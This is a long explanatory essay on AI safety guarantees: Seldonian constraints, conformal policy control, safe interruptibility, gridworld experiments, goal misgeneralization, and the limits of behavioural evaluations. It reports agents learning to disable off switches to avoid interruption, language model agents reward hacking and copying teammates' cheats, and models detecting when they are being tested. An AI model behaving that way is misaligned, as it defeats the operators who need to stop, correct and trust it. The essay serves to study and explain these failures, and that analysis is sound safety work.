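In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data, and always did with about five months. A version without the constraint always changed the policy, and with little data it often made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. After about 75 days of data, the unconstrained version's changes were safe at least 95% of the time. The constrained version began to return solutions frequently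 at roughly the same point, so the guarantee added little delay.

But time spent with high blood sugar increased. The researchers point out that the algorithm had no constraint against this. When they made high blood sugar the constraint instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 candidates, and every one either increased high blood sugar or did worse on the overall objective, so "no solution found" was correct.

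### A guarantee on the procedure and the policy in hand

An algorithm can satisfy the constraint at δ = 0.05 even if every policy it returns is unsafe. If it returns a policy on 4% of datasets and "no solution found" on the other 96%, the probability of an unsafe result is only 4%. A user who receives a policy from this algorithm and takes the guarantee to mean that the policy is 95% likely to be safe would always be wrong.

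This can happen when a task has no safe solution, or when candidate selection rarely finds one, so that the only candidates to pass are unsafe ones that pass by chance. Less extreme cases are more plausible. Suppose that 10% of candidates are safe and pass the test 80% of the time, while the other 90% are unsafe and pass 4% of the time. Out of 1,000 datasets, the algorithm would return about 80 safe policies and 36 unsafe ones. It would return an unsafe policy for only 3.6% of datasets, but 31% of the policies it returned would be unsafe.

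The unsafe share of returned policies can be as high as δ divided by the share of datasets on which the algorithm returns a policy. If it always returns one, as the grade predictor did, that limit is δ. If it returns a policy for only half of the datasets, a δ of 0.05 allows 10% of the returned policies to be unsafe. Anyone relying on such an algorithm therefore needs to know both δ and how often it returns a policy.

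δ is an upper bound on the chance that an unsafe policy passes, and the actual chance is often lower. The Hoeffding test is much stricter than its δ when failures are rare. With 10,000 samples and both δ and the failure limit set to 0.05, a policy that fails slightly more than 5% of the time would almost never pass, because it would need 377 failures or fewer and about 500 are typical. A t-test on well-behaved data has an error rate much closer to δ, and a policy just over the limit can pass nearly 5% of the time.

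A user who gets "no solution found" may collect new data and run the algorithm again, which weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues note that over k runs the probability of at least one unsafe result can be as high as kδ. After 20 runs at δ = 0.05, that bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. They leave it to future work to develop a guarantee that stays valid over any number of runs.

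A guarantee on the procedure is most useful when people run the procedure many times and can't inspect every result. If a clinic used a Seldonian algorithm to tune insulin calculators for 10,000 patients, each with their own data, it could expect at most 500 patients to end up with a worse policy. That limit is useful to the clinic even though it wouldn't know which patients were affected. The guarantee is much less useful to a developer who trains one model for all its customers.

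### What the proof assumes

The safety test also assumes that the data come from the same distribution as the cases the policy will handle in use. The guarantee covers only the environment that produced the data, which is E in the earlier formula. It no longer applies if a university changes its entrance exam or starts to attract different applicants. Thomas and colleagues list as an open question whether bounds that tolerate a slight shift could help. A larger shift can reveal goal misgeneralization, in which a policy pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

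The second assumption is that somebody specified the harm. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The rise in high blood sugar was a mild example, since any doctor would have thought of it.

Like any algorithm claim of this form, the constraint also doesn't cover harm that occurs before the policy is finished. The algorithm learned from days on which the simulated patient used insulin settings from across the physician's range, including some that caused frequent low blood sugar. Those days would have been dangerous for a real patient, whatever the final policy.

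### Regulating a policy that someone else trained

If the safety test doesn't depend on how the candidate policy was produced, the guarantee can be developed separately from the training. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, starting with an old policy whose risk is acceptable and a new one that performs better but that nobody has shown to be safe. The method needs only the probabilities that the two policies give to each action and a record of what happened under the old one, so it works without access to the new policy's training.

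The method limits how far the new policy may depart from the old. For each action, it takes the new policy's probability or β times the old policy's, whichever is smaller, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the old policy takes an action 1% of the time, the new one takes it 20% of the time, and β is 5, the cap lowers the 20% to 5%, which becomes about 5.9% after rescaling. A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

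To choose β, the method starts low and works upwards. At each value it estimates the risk of the capped policy by reweighting the old records, much as in the insulin experiment, and adds an allowance for the next case turning out as badly as possible. It stops before the estimate exceeds α, the risk that the user will tolerate. The theorem then limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × s,

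where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much the chosen β shifts, in relative terms, when one record replaces another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and s = 0.02, the limit is 0.069. The theorem applies to exact weights, which take too long to compute, so in practice Prinster and colleagues estimate them.

In one experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial task modelled on protein design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's rules. With the cap, the researchers could hold that share near a level they chose. Moderate limits slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts. These limits still allowed more than 60% of proposals to break the rules, which is tolerable when a bad proposal only wastes a test, but not when an error could harm a hospital patient.

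The two guarantees also differ in form. A Seldonian algorithm keeps the policy's risk under the limit for at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets. Conformal policy control limits the loss averaged over both the situations the policy encounters and the possible sets of records used to set β. An average loss of 0.05 could mean a loss of 0.05 every time, or it could mean that one set of records in 20 produces a policy that always fails and the other 19 produce policies that never do. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions and that it depends on the mix of situations staying stable.

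Their method is a useful alternative where a trusted policy already exists, because it can return a policy between the old one and the new one, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only accept or reject the new one. The guarantee still belongs to a procedure that turns records into a policy, but it now comes from a final step that someone else can add after training.

### Why frontier language models have no such guarantee

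A safety test needs only the model's behaviour on fresh samples, so a language model's size and opacity are not the main obstacle to using one. A developer could add the test at the end of any training run. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) did this with three small language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

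The researchers trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then trained the language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a deliberately pessimistic limit. They used a t-test on prompts held back from training to determine whether to return the language model or "no solution found". They report that the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

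"Safe" here means that the cost model's average score on a fixed distribution of prompts is below a threshold. The test can't detect any kind of harm that the cost model fails to recognise. An average can also hide a few terrible answers among many harmless ones. The test scores single replies to a set of prompts, so it doesn't cover an agent that uses tools or an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works.

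The threshold is hard to interpret. Like an ordinary reward model, the cost model learns from comparisons between answers, which determine only the differences between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. An earlier method added terms to the training objective that pushed harmful answers' scores up and harmless answers' scores down, which gives zero some meaning. Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out.

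Each of these problems is larger for a frontier model. Some of the harms that worry people most are too hard to define to be scored, or too dangerous to stage in a test. Users and attackers adapt after release, so developers have no fixed distribution to sample from. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave differently in the test. Even without these difficulties, establishing a limit of one failure in a million tasks would take about 3 million independent tasks without a failure, using a bound suited to yes-or-no outcomes, or about 1.5 trillion using Hoeffding's inequality.

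The developer also has to accept that training may produce no usable model. A Seldonian guarantee depends on discarding any candidate that fails the safety test, but a company that has spent heavily on a training run will be tempted to adjust the model and test it again. Every retry uses up some of the allowed failure probability, δ, and if the company uses the test data to guide its adjustments, the bound no longer holds.

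Conformal policy control at least offers a fallback, since the developer could use last year's model as the trusted policy. But a language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. If the new model makes each token in a 1,000-token answer just 1% more likely than the old model does, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely. A tight cap on that ratio would suppress many of the answers that make the new model better. A loose cap would require far more evidence from the old model's records, because they contain few examples of what only the new model tends to do.

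## What an algorithm disposes its policies to do

A Seldonian algorithm limits how often training produces a policy that causes one specified kind of harm. Learning algorithms can also give their policies particular tendencies. In one well-studied case, whether an agent learns to avoid interruption can depend on a single term in its learning rule.

### Learning to avoid the off button

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is then worth at most 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its rewards will learn to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interventions changed the task. A robot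 that could disable its off button might learn to do so, because being shut down reduces its reward.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions, even when people interrupt it repeatedly during training. Such an agent neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. In their definition, an interruption replaces the agent's action with another, such as stopping, and leaves the environment as it was.

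Two classic learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this point. Both keep a table Q(s, a) that estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the relevant entry towards the reward r just received plus an estimate of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions available in the next state s′.
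- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes in s′.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an operator forces the robot to stop in s′, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action there, so the forced stop doesn't lower its estimate. Sarsa uses the value of stopping, so it lowers its estimates for states where operators tend to step in.

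In an example from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, an agent can earn 1 per step in a place where an operator may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step in a place where nobody will. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, the first place is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, and the second is worth 1.8. If the operator forces an action that earns nothing at least half the time, the first place is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning keeps its estimate of 2 and stays with the first place, whereas Sarsa learns to avoid the operator by switching to the second.

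Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. In its update, the next action a′ must be drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator forced a different action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense.

These results hold in the limit, as learning continues forever. For Q-learning and Sarsa, they also assume a finite world in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If operators always interrupted the agent at the edge of a cliff, it would never learn what else it could do there, so at first some presses of the button must have no effect. Under one schedule that the proofs allow, the chance that a press has no effect after t steps is 1/ln t, which is still about 7% after a million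 steps. A designer can reduce this chance, but the agent then explores less.

### Which objectives ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to other learning methods and other kinds of interference. They add a function P(a | π, s) to the standard model of reinforcement learning. The function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. It can describe an operator's override, a software constraint, a worn-out motor or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

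They then work out which policies satisfy four common training objectives:

- Reward maximisation selects the policy that earns the most total reward in practice, as evolution strategies do by trying out many variants. Overrides affect that total, so the policy can learn to stay away from supervised places and also to choose actions that don't trigger an override.
- Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, requires that Q(s, a) equal the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best next action. P doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as it would be without overrides.
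- The virtual policy value, used by the modified Sarsa, takes the next action from the agent's own policy. P is absent here too, and the policy again ignores overrides.
- The empirical policy value, used by ordinary Sarsa, takes the next action from what the agent really did. The policy then allows for overrides in later steps but not in the current one, so it can learn to avoid supervised places but not to disguise its present action.

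How an algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether its objective contains the actions the agent actually carried out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) instead distinguished off-policy methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, from on-policy methods, which learn about the policy they follow. It used this distinction to explain why Q-learning, which is off-policy, ignores interruptions and Sarsa, which is on-policy, does not. But the modified Sarsa is on-policy and ends with the same policy as Q-learning. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies are also both on-policy, yet they respond to overrides differently.

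Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce agents that maximise reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can use this to keep agents blind to some features of their environment, making them easier to control.

### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built a set of test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In the off-switch world, an agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for every step. The short route passes through a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off to one side disables the interruption.

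Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the lengths of the two routes. The short one takes 8 steps and pays 50 − 8 = 42 if nothing interrupts the agent. An interrupted episode pays about −100. The average is therefore

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29.

The route via the button takes 12 steps and always yields a reward of 38. An agent that maximises reward will press the button, and would do so even if interruptions were rare. With interruption probability p, the short route yields an average of 42 − 142p, which is better than 38 only if p is below about 2.8%.

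Q-learning compares 42 with 38 and takes the short route. Leike and colleagues found the same split in two larger neural-network systems. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, and Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow behaved this way only after a small change to the code. The interruption held the agent in place by replacing its move left with a move up. Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from the move up that the agent actually made, rather than the move left it had proposed. Upward moves on that tile lead nowhere even without an interruption, so staying put after one taught the agent nothing false about the environment. If Rainbow had recorded the move left, going left from this tile would have appeared to fail often. Q-learning takes into account how the environment responds to actions, so it would have learned to prefer the button.

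The guarantee therefore depends on how the interruption enters the environment. Suppose an operator stops a delivery robot with a radio command, and the software records the action as "stop". A Q-learning robot will ignore this override when it learns. If the operator cuts the power to the wheels instead, the robot records that it chose "forward" and didn't move. It will learn that driving forward works badly near that operator, and it may learn to take another route, even though the algorithm and the operator's intention are the same in both cases. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, still treats Langlois and Everitt's model as the closest formal description of interruptions in which an outside system briefly takes over.

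Q-learning ignores interruptions, which removes one incentive to tamper with the means of interruption but does not prevent tampering. If the button lay on the shortest route, a Q-learning agent would step on it as readily as on any other tile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more broadly. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanism. It recommends building such controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, which makes them part of the deployment environment.

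### The cost of ignoring overrides

An agent that ignores overrides also ignores some kinds of damage to itself, because the function P describes both. Leike and colleagues show this in another gridworld, where a flask of whisky lies on the direct route to a pile of gold. Drinking it earns 5 extra points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. In Gallego's version, an agent that walks round the flask scores 44 points, while one that drinks from it typically ends with about 1.

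Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so it learns to drink. Ordinary Sarsa includes the stumbling caused by drinking in its estimates, so it learns to go around the drink. Langlois and Everitt trained all four kinds of algorithm on slightly altered versions of the two worlds, and none behaved well in both.

| Algorithm | Objective | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
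|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | No | Yes |
| Modified Sarsa | Virtual policy value | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reward maximisation | Yes | No |

A designer can get both behaviours from Q-learning by choosing which moves it records for each disturbance. If it records the moves the agent intended when whisky makes it stumble, it treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. It learns to leave the off switch alone if it records the moves the operator forced. But someone has to decide before training which disturbances the agent should plan around. The method also fails when an override depends on more than the action the policy proposes in the current state, as when a supervisor inspects the whole policy.

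### Safety while the agent is learning

Overrides can protect people while an agent is making mistakes, but they don't make the final policy safe. A car that learns with a safety driver may never hit anything in training and still be dangerous once the driver leaves. Unsafe training can also produce a safe policy, as in the island gridworld of Leike and colleagues. A robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal without touching the water, and it receives its distance from the water at every step. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

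Safe exploration methods aim to keep the agent within limits from the first episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm with such a guarantee. It assigns a cost to unwanted events, such as collisions, and sets a limit d on the expected cost of an episode. With probability at least 1 − 2δ (95% if δ is 0.025), every policy the algorithm runs during training stays within that limit, as does the final policy.

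The algorithm doesn't know how the world will respond to its actions, so it works with many guesses:

1. It draws a large number of random models of the world, enough that at least one is probably close to the truth.
2. As data arrive, it adjusts the models to keep them within the range that the data allow.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that meets two conditions. Its expected cost must stay under a slightly lowered limit in every model, and running it must yield enough new information.
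4. It runs that policy for one episode and repeats the process. When no safe policy would yield enough information, it stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it can find.

At least one model is probably close to the real world, and the lowered limit allows for the remaining difference. A policy that passes in every model should therefore pass in reality. The guarantee can fail in two ways, each with probability at most δ. All the models may be too far from the truth, or the range calculated from the data may not contain it.

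This requires knowing a lot about the environment before training starts. The designers need a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe in every environment the model allows. Vignola and colleagues say that without such knowledge no policy can be certified as safe. The final policy is also nearly optimal only among those that the algorithm can reach through a series of safe changes, so the algorithm may miss a better policy if every path to it passes through unsafe ones.

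The limit d applies to an average. If a collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies the limit. Vignola and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the result to limits that apply at every moment.

They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres. They first trained a policy on recordings of real drives, then let the car learn on the track. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the average of its cost estimates incurred higher costs during training. The result is encouraging, but it comes from three runs, and the car used a group of neural networks in place of the models that the proof assumes. The proof also requires a number of models that grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, though Vignola and colleagues found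 that far fewer were enough in practice.

### The same algorithm with a different goal

The results so far suggest that the choice of algorithm can determine some of a policy's tendencies in advance. Goal misgeneralization is the main counterexample. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and nothing else earns any, so the agent is rewarded for exactly what the designers want.

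In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They then trained other agents with the same method and reward, but placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem.

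Someone who thinks that safety belongs to the algorithm could reply that the training levels are part of the algorithm, so the researchers compared two different algorithms and found that one was safer. That is a reasonable definition of the algorithm, but designers then have to know which features of the training levels to vary, and by how much. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a small region around that corner, the agent still went to the corner. The region had to be quite large before the agent reliably went to the cheese.

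Sometimes the training data don't determine the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the training method.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on the biases of the network and the training method, and on chance, including the random initial weights. They also found goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask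 for. When the model was then given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Nobody had changed the model's weights, so this tendency came from the examples in the prompt.

Scores in *CoinRun* can also mislead, because an agent can often get the coin without looking for it. In a 2023 replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could easily have come from dodging monsters and holes.

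Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary method that used unrewarded data from the new levels to produce two candidates for the intended goal. After a person chose the right one, further training raised the share of levels in which the agent got the coin to 71.70%. That was real progress at the time, although the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

### Language models in the gridworlds

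Language models have habits from earlier training before they see a gridworld. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models text versions of the grids that listed the possible moves but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 out of 42 on the safety measure, which counts only the uninterrupted episodes. But its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, and when the tile stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the object up. It left the off switch alone because it had misunderstood the task, so its score is weak evidence of how it would treat an off switch it recognised.

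Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the worlds. In two of these, the visible reward differs from what the designers want. One is a boat race, in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. The models learned to step back and forth on a single tile and never completed a lap. In the other, the agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut, but only while a supervisor is present. Training there raised the visible reward much more than the hidden score, which always counts the penalty.

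They attribute both failures to poor exploration, since the models found a rewarding strategy early and never tried the safe one. Finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves all failed to help. But better exploration might not have helped much either, because the reward does little to favour the intended behaviour. In the boat race, stepping back and forth earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, the same as sailing round the track. In the supervisor world, Gallego gives the visible reward as 47 for the unpunished shortcut and 41 for the long way round. The best strategy for visible reward is to take the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. This averages 44 on visible reward and 29 on the hidden score. The largest model reached about 40 and 25, so it had come close to maximising the reward it received. In CoinRun, by contrast,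 the reward was right but the policy learned something else.

The training method was GRPO, which compares several complete attempts at a task and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO is closer to reward maximisation than to Q-learning, so there is little reason to expect models trained this way to ignore interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any models in the off-switch world, so their experiments don't test this.

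Gallego tried to change the behaviour of language models without training them. The models received a description of how each world worked, with no mention of safety. In the off-switch world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the longer route and pressed the button. In other runs, the model received a warning whenever a step was dangerous, and it wrote rules for itself after every three attempts. It soon switched to the short route. The method still worked when half of the harmless steps also triggered warnings.

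The model wrote a rule to avoid cell B as a dangerous hazard and to treat the interruption tile as safe. The rule produced the right behaviour, but the button was not a hazard to the agent. The agent needed to leave it alone so that people could stop the agent. A rule about cell B doesn't cover an off switch elsewhere, whereas Q-learning's indifference covers any override that replaces the agent's action. The rule also existed only in the prompt, so the model would go back to pressing the button if its weights were copied to another machine without that prompt.

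## What testing a trained policy can show

A behavioural evaluation judges a trained policy by what it does on chosen inputs or tasks. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal despite a sensible reward and a standard learning method, and Langosco and colleagues discovered this only by running the finished agents on new levels. Developers of language models also rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

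According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting these tests, a safety evaluation essentially checks whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. It measures whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, rather than measuring specific capabilities. Some inputs come from users who want something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves. Others come from users who mean no harm but could still be harmed, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug.

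If k of n runs are failures, the fraction k/n estimates the risk R(π, E). π is the policy that the testers ran, and E is the environment they built for it, which consists of a distribution of prompts or tasks, a harness, and any simulated users or files. In practice, the grader, a person or program, determines the failure set by deciding which runs were failures. Changing the policy, the environment or the grader changes what k/n estimates. Anthropic is open about this dependence. When it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations.

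### Four claims from one set of tests

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a charity whose agent leaked no donor details in 10,000 tests. The charity could make four different reports, and each would need different evidence.

The claim that no leak occurred in the tests is about the past, so it needs only a grader that would have noticed a leak. Even that can be hard to get. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures on how often models cheated in its evaluations, either by going outside the scope of a task or by breaking an explicit rule. A language model monitored the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found. AISI still treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that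 its own figures on cheating show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

Testers can make grading easier by planting detectable shortcuts in tasks. Efroni (2026) did this for a set of programming tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, so that software can automatically identify when an agent takes a shortcut. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared ways of catching agents that edit the test files or write the expected answers into their code. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little.

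An agent passes a test suite when its recorded results meet a standard, such as at most one leak in 10,000 tests. A pass therefore means only as much as that standard. A developer can also raise a model's score without making it safer by training it on the test questions. For this reason, the security company Gray Swan keeps the test items behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, private.

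"The agent will not leak in deployment" is a prediction, so it needs premises about deployment as well as test results. No finite number of tests can establish that the agent cannot leak. The charity could establish this by removing the agent's access to the records, but it would then be relying on the environment rather than the policy.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In one of its examples, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. Even if the measurement is accurate, the cells could be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, passing a test doesn't by itself establish that a policy is safe in use.

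### What 10,000 clean tests allow

Suppose the charity's tests are independent and each has the same unknown probability p of a leak. The chance of no leaks in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3.0. If no test leaks, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p, because any higher p would have made that result less than 5% likely. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

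| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Daily failures allowed at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound of 300 failures a day is the highest figure reasonably consistent with 10,000 tests that found no leaks, and the true rate could be zero. If the tests had found one leak, the bound would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000. If they had found none but the grader missed one leak in five, the bound would be about 3.75 in 10,000.

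The assumption of independence matters much more. Testers often run the same prompt many times because a language model's answers vary. Suppose the charity's 10,000 tests were 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and whether the agent leaked depended almost entirely on the prompt. The repeats would add very little information, so the charity would in effect have run 100 tests, and its bound would be 3 in 100, a hundred times higher.

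### From the tests to deployment

To apply the bound to deployment, the charity needs three premises:

- The inputs and harness in the tests are representative of those in use.
- The policy in use is the one that the testers ran.
- The policy behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

The test results don't establish any of these, and each can be false while the results are perfectly accurate.

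### Representative inputs

A small gap in test coverage can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose the tests left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, such as requests in a language the testers don't speak. The agent might fail on all of these, so the overall bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, or from 300 failures a day to about 10,300. More tests of the kinds already covered can lower that bound by at most 300 failures a day.

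User reports give some idea of what a test suite might leave out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about misbehaving AI agents and sorts them with a language model. Of 3,607 incidents, 43.4% involved overeagerness and 17.2% involved destructive actions. Only 6% involved reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. Tests for reward hacking alone would have missed most of what these users complained about. But nobody verified the reports, and people probably post about some kinds of trouble more than others. The collection also can't provide a failure rate, because it doesn't count uses that went well.

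Attackers are an especially unrepresentative part of the population. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. The safeguards of the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The failure rate per campaign is therefore more informative about persistent attackers than the failure rate per prompt.

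### The harness in the test

The harness can change a score more than the choice of model does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

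Some of these experiments changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Testing each agent alone would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often the same models cheat in a team.

The wording of a request can matter as much. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types of exploit. When the prompt explicitly asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A tester who used only the first prompt would have called the two models equally prone to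 cheating, although the test had measured their ability to find exploits. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* also found that results for OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

This sensitivity is partly a property of the policy. A model that cheats only when its teammates do has a different disposition from one that cheats regardless. Testers can find this difference by varying the harness, but not from a single score in one harness. The charity should therefore test its agent in the harness it will use, with realistic records and instructions, and test it again when these change.

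### The same policy

Any further training produces a new policy. Test results from the earlier policy may still be a good guide to the new one if a little training changes a policy only a little, but experiments show that this isn't always so. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in other domains as well.

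In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers used models to write 8,993 tasks. The tasks varied in how much harm a cheat would do and whether there was any oversight, and each prompt explained how the reward would be calculated. Fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor made it cheat successfully much more often on tasks where the harm was serious. A human check found that 88% of the tasks that allowed cheating worked as intended, but only 64% of the tasks that didn't allow it, so the evidence for this finding comes mainly from the first group.

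Both experiments used bad training examples, so they don't show that fine-tuning a model on accurate insurance records will make it dishonest. But a few percent of bad data could easily get into a company's dataset unnoticed, and the damage may appear in tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning, where the company is unlikely to look.

A developer can test its own updates before releasing them, but if it sells fine-tuning as a service or publishes its weights, it can't test every policy that customers make. To promise anything about all those policies, it would need a claim about the fine-tuning procedure that allows for uncertainty about the customer's data. That is a claim about the algorithm, and testing the original model doesn't support it.

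An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* examines the "mis-evolution" of agents that expand their own memory and tools. In Vaid's results, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. This report treats memory as part of the environment, so the policy itself is the same. But testers who start every run with a blank memory are not testing the conditions that a long-running agent will face.

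### The same behaviour when nobody is testing

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues measured it in eight experiments on 37 open-weight models from seven families (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026). They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance, but even the best scored 0.714, which is far from reliable detection.

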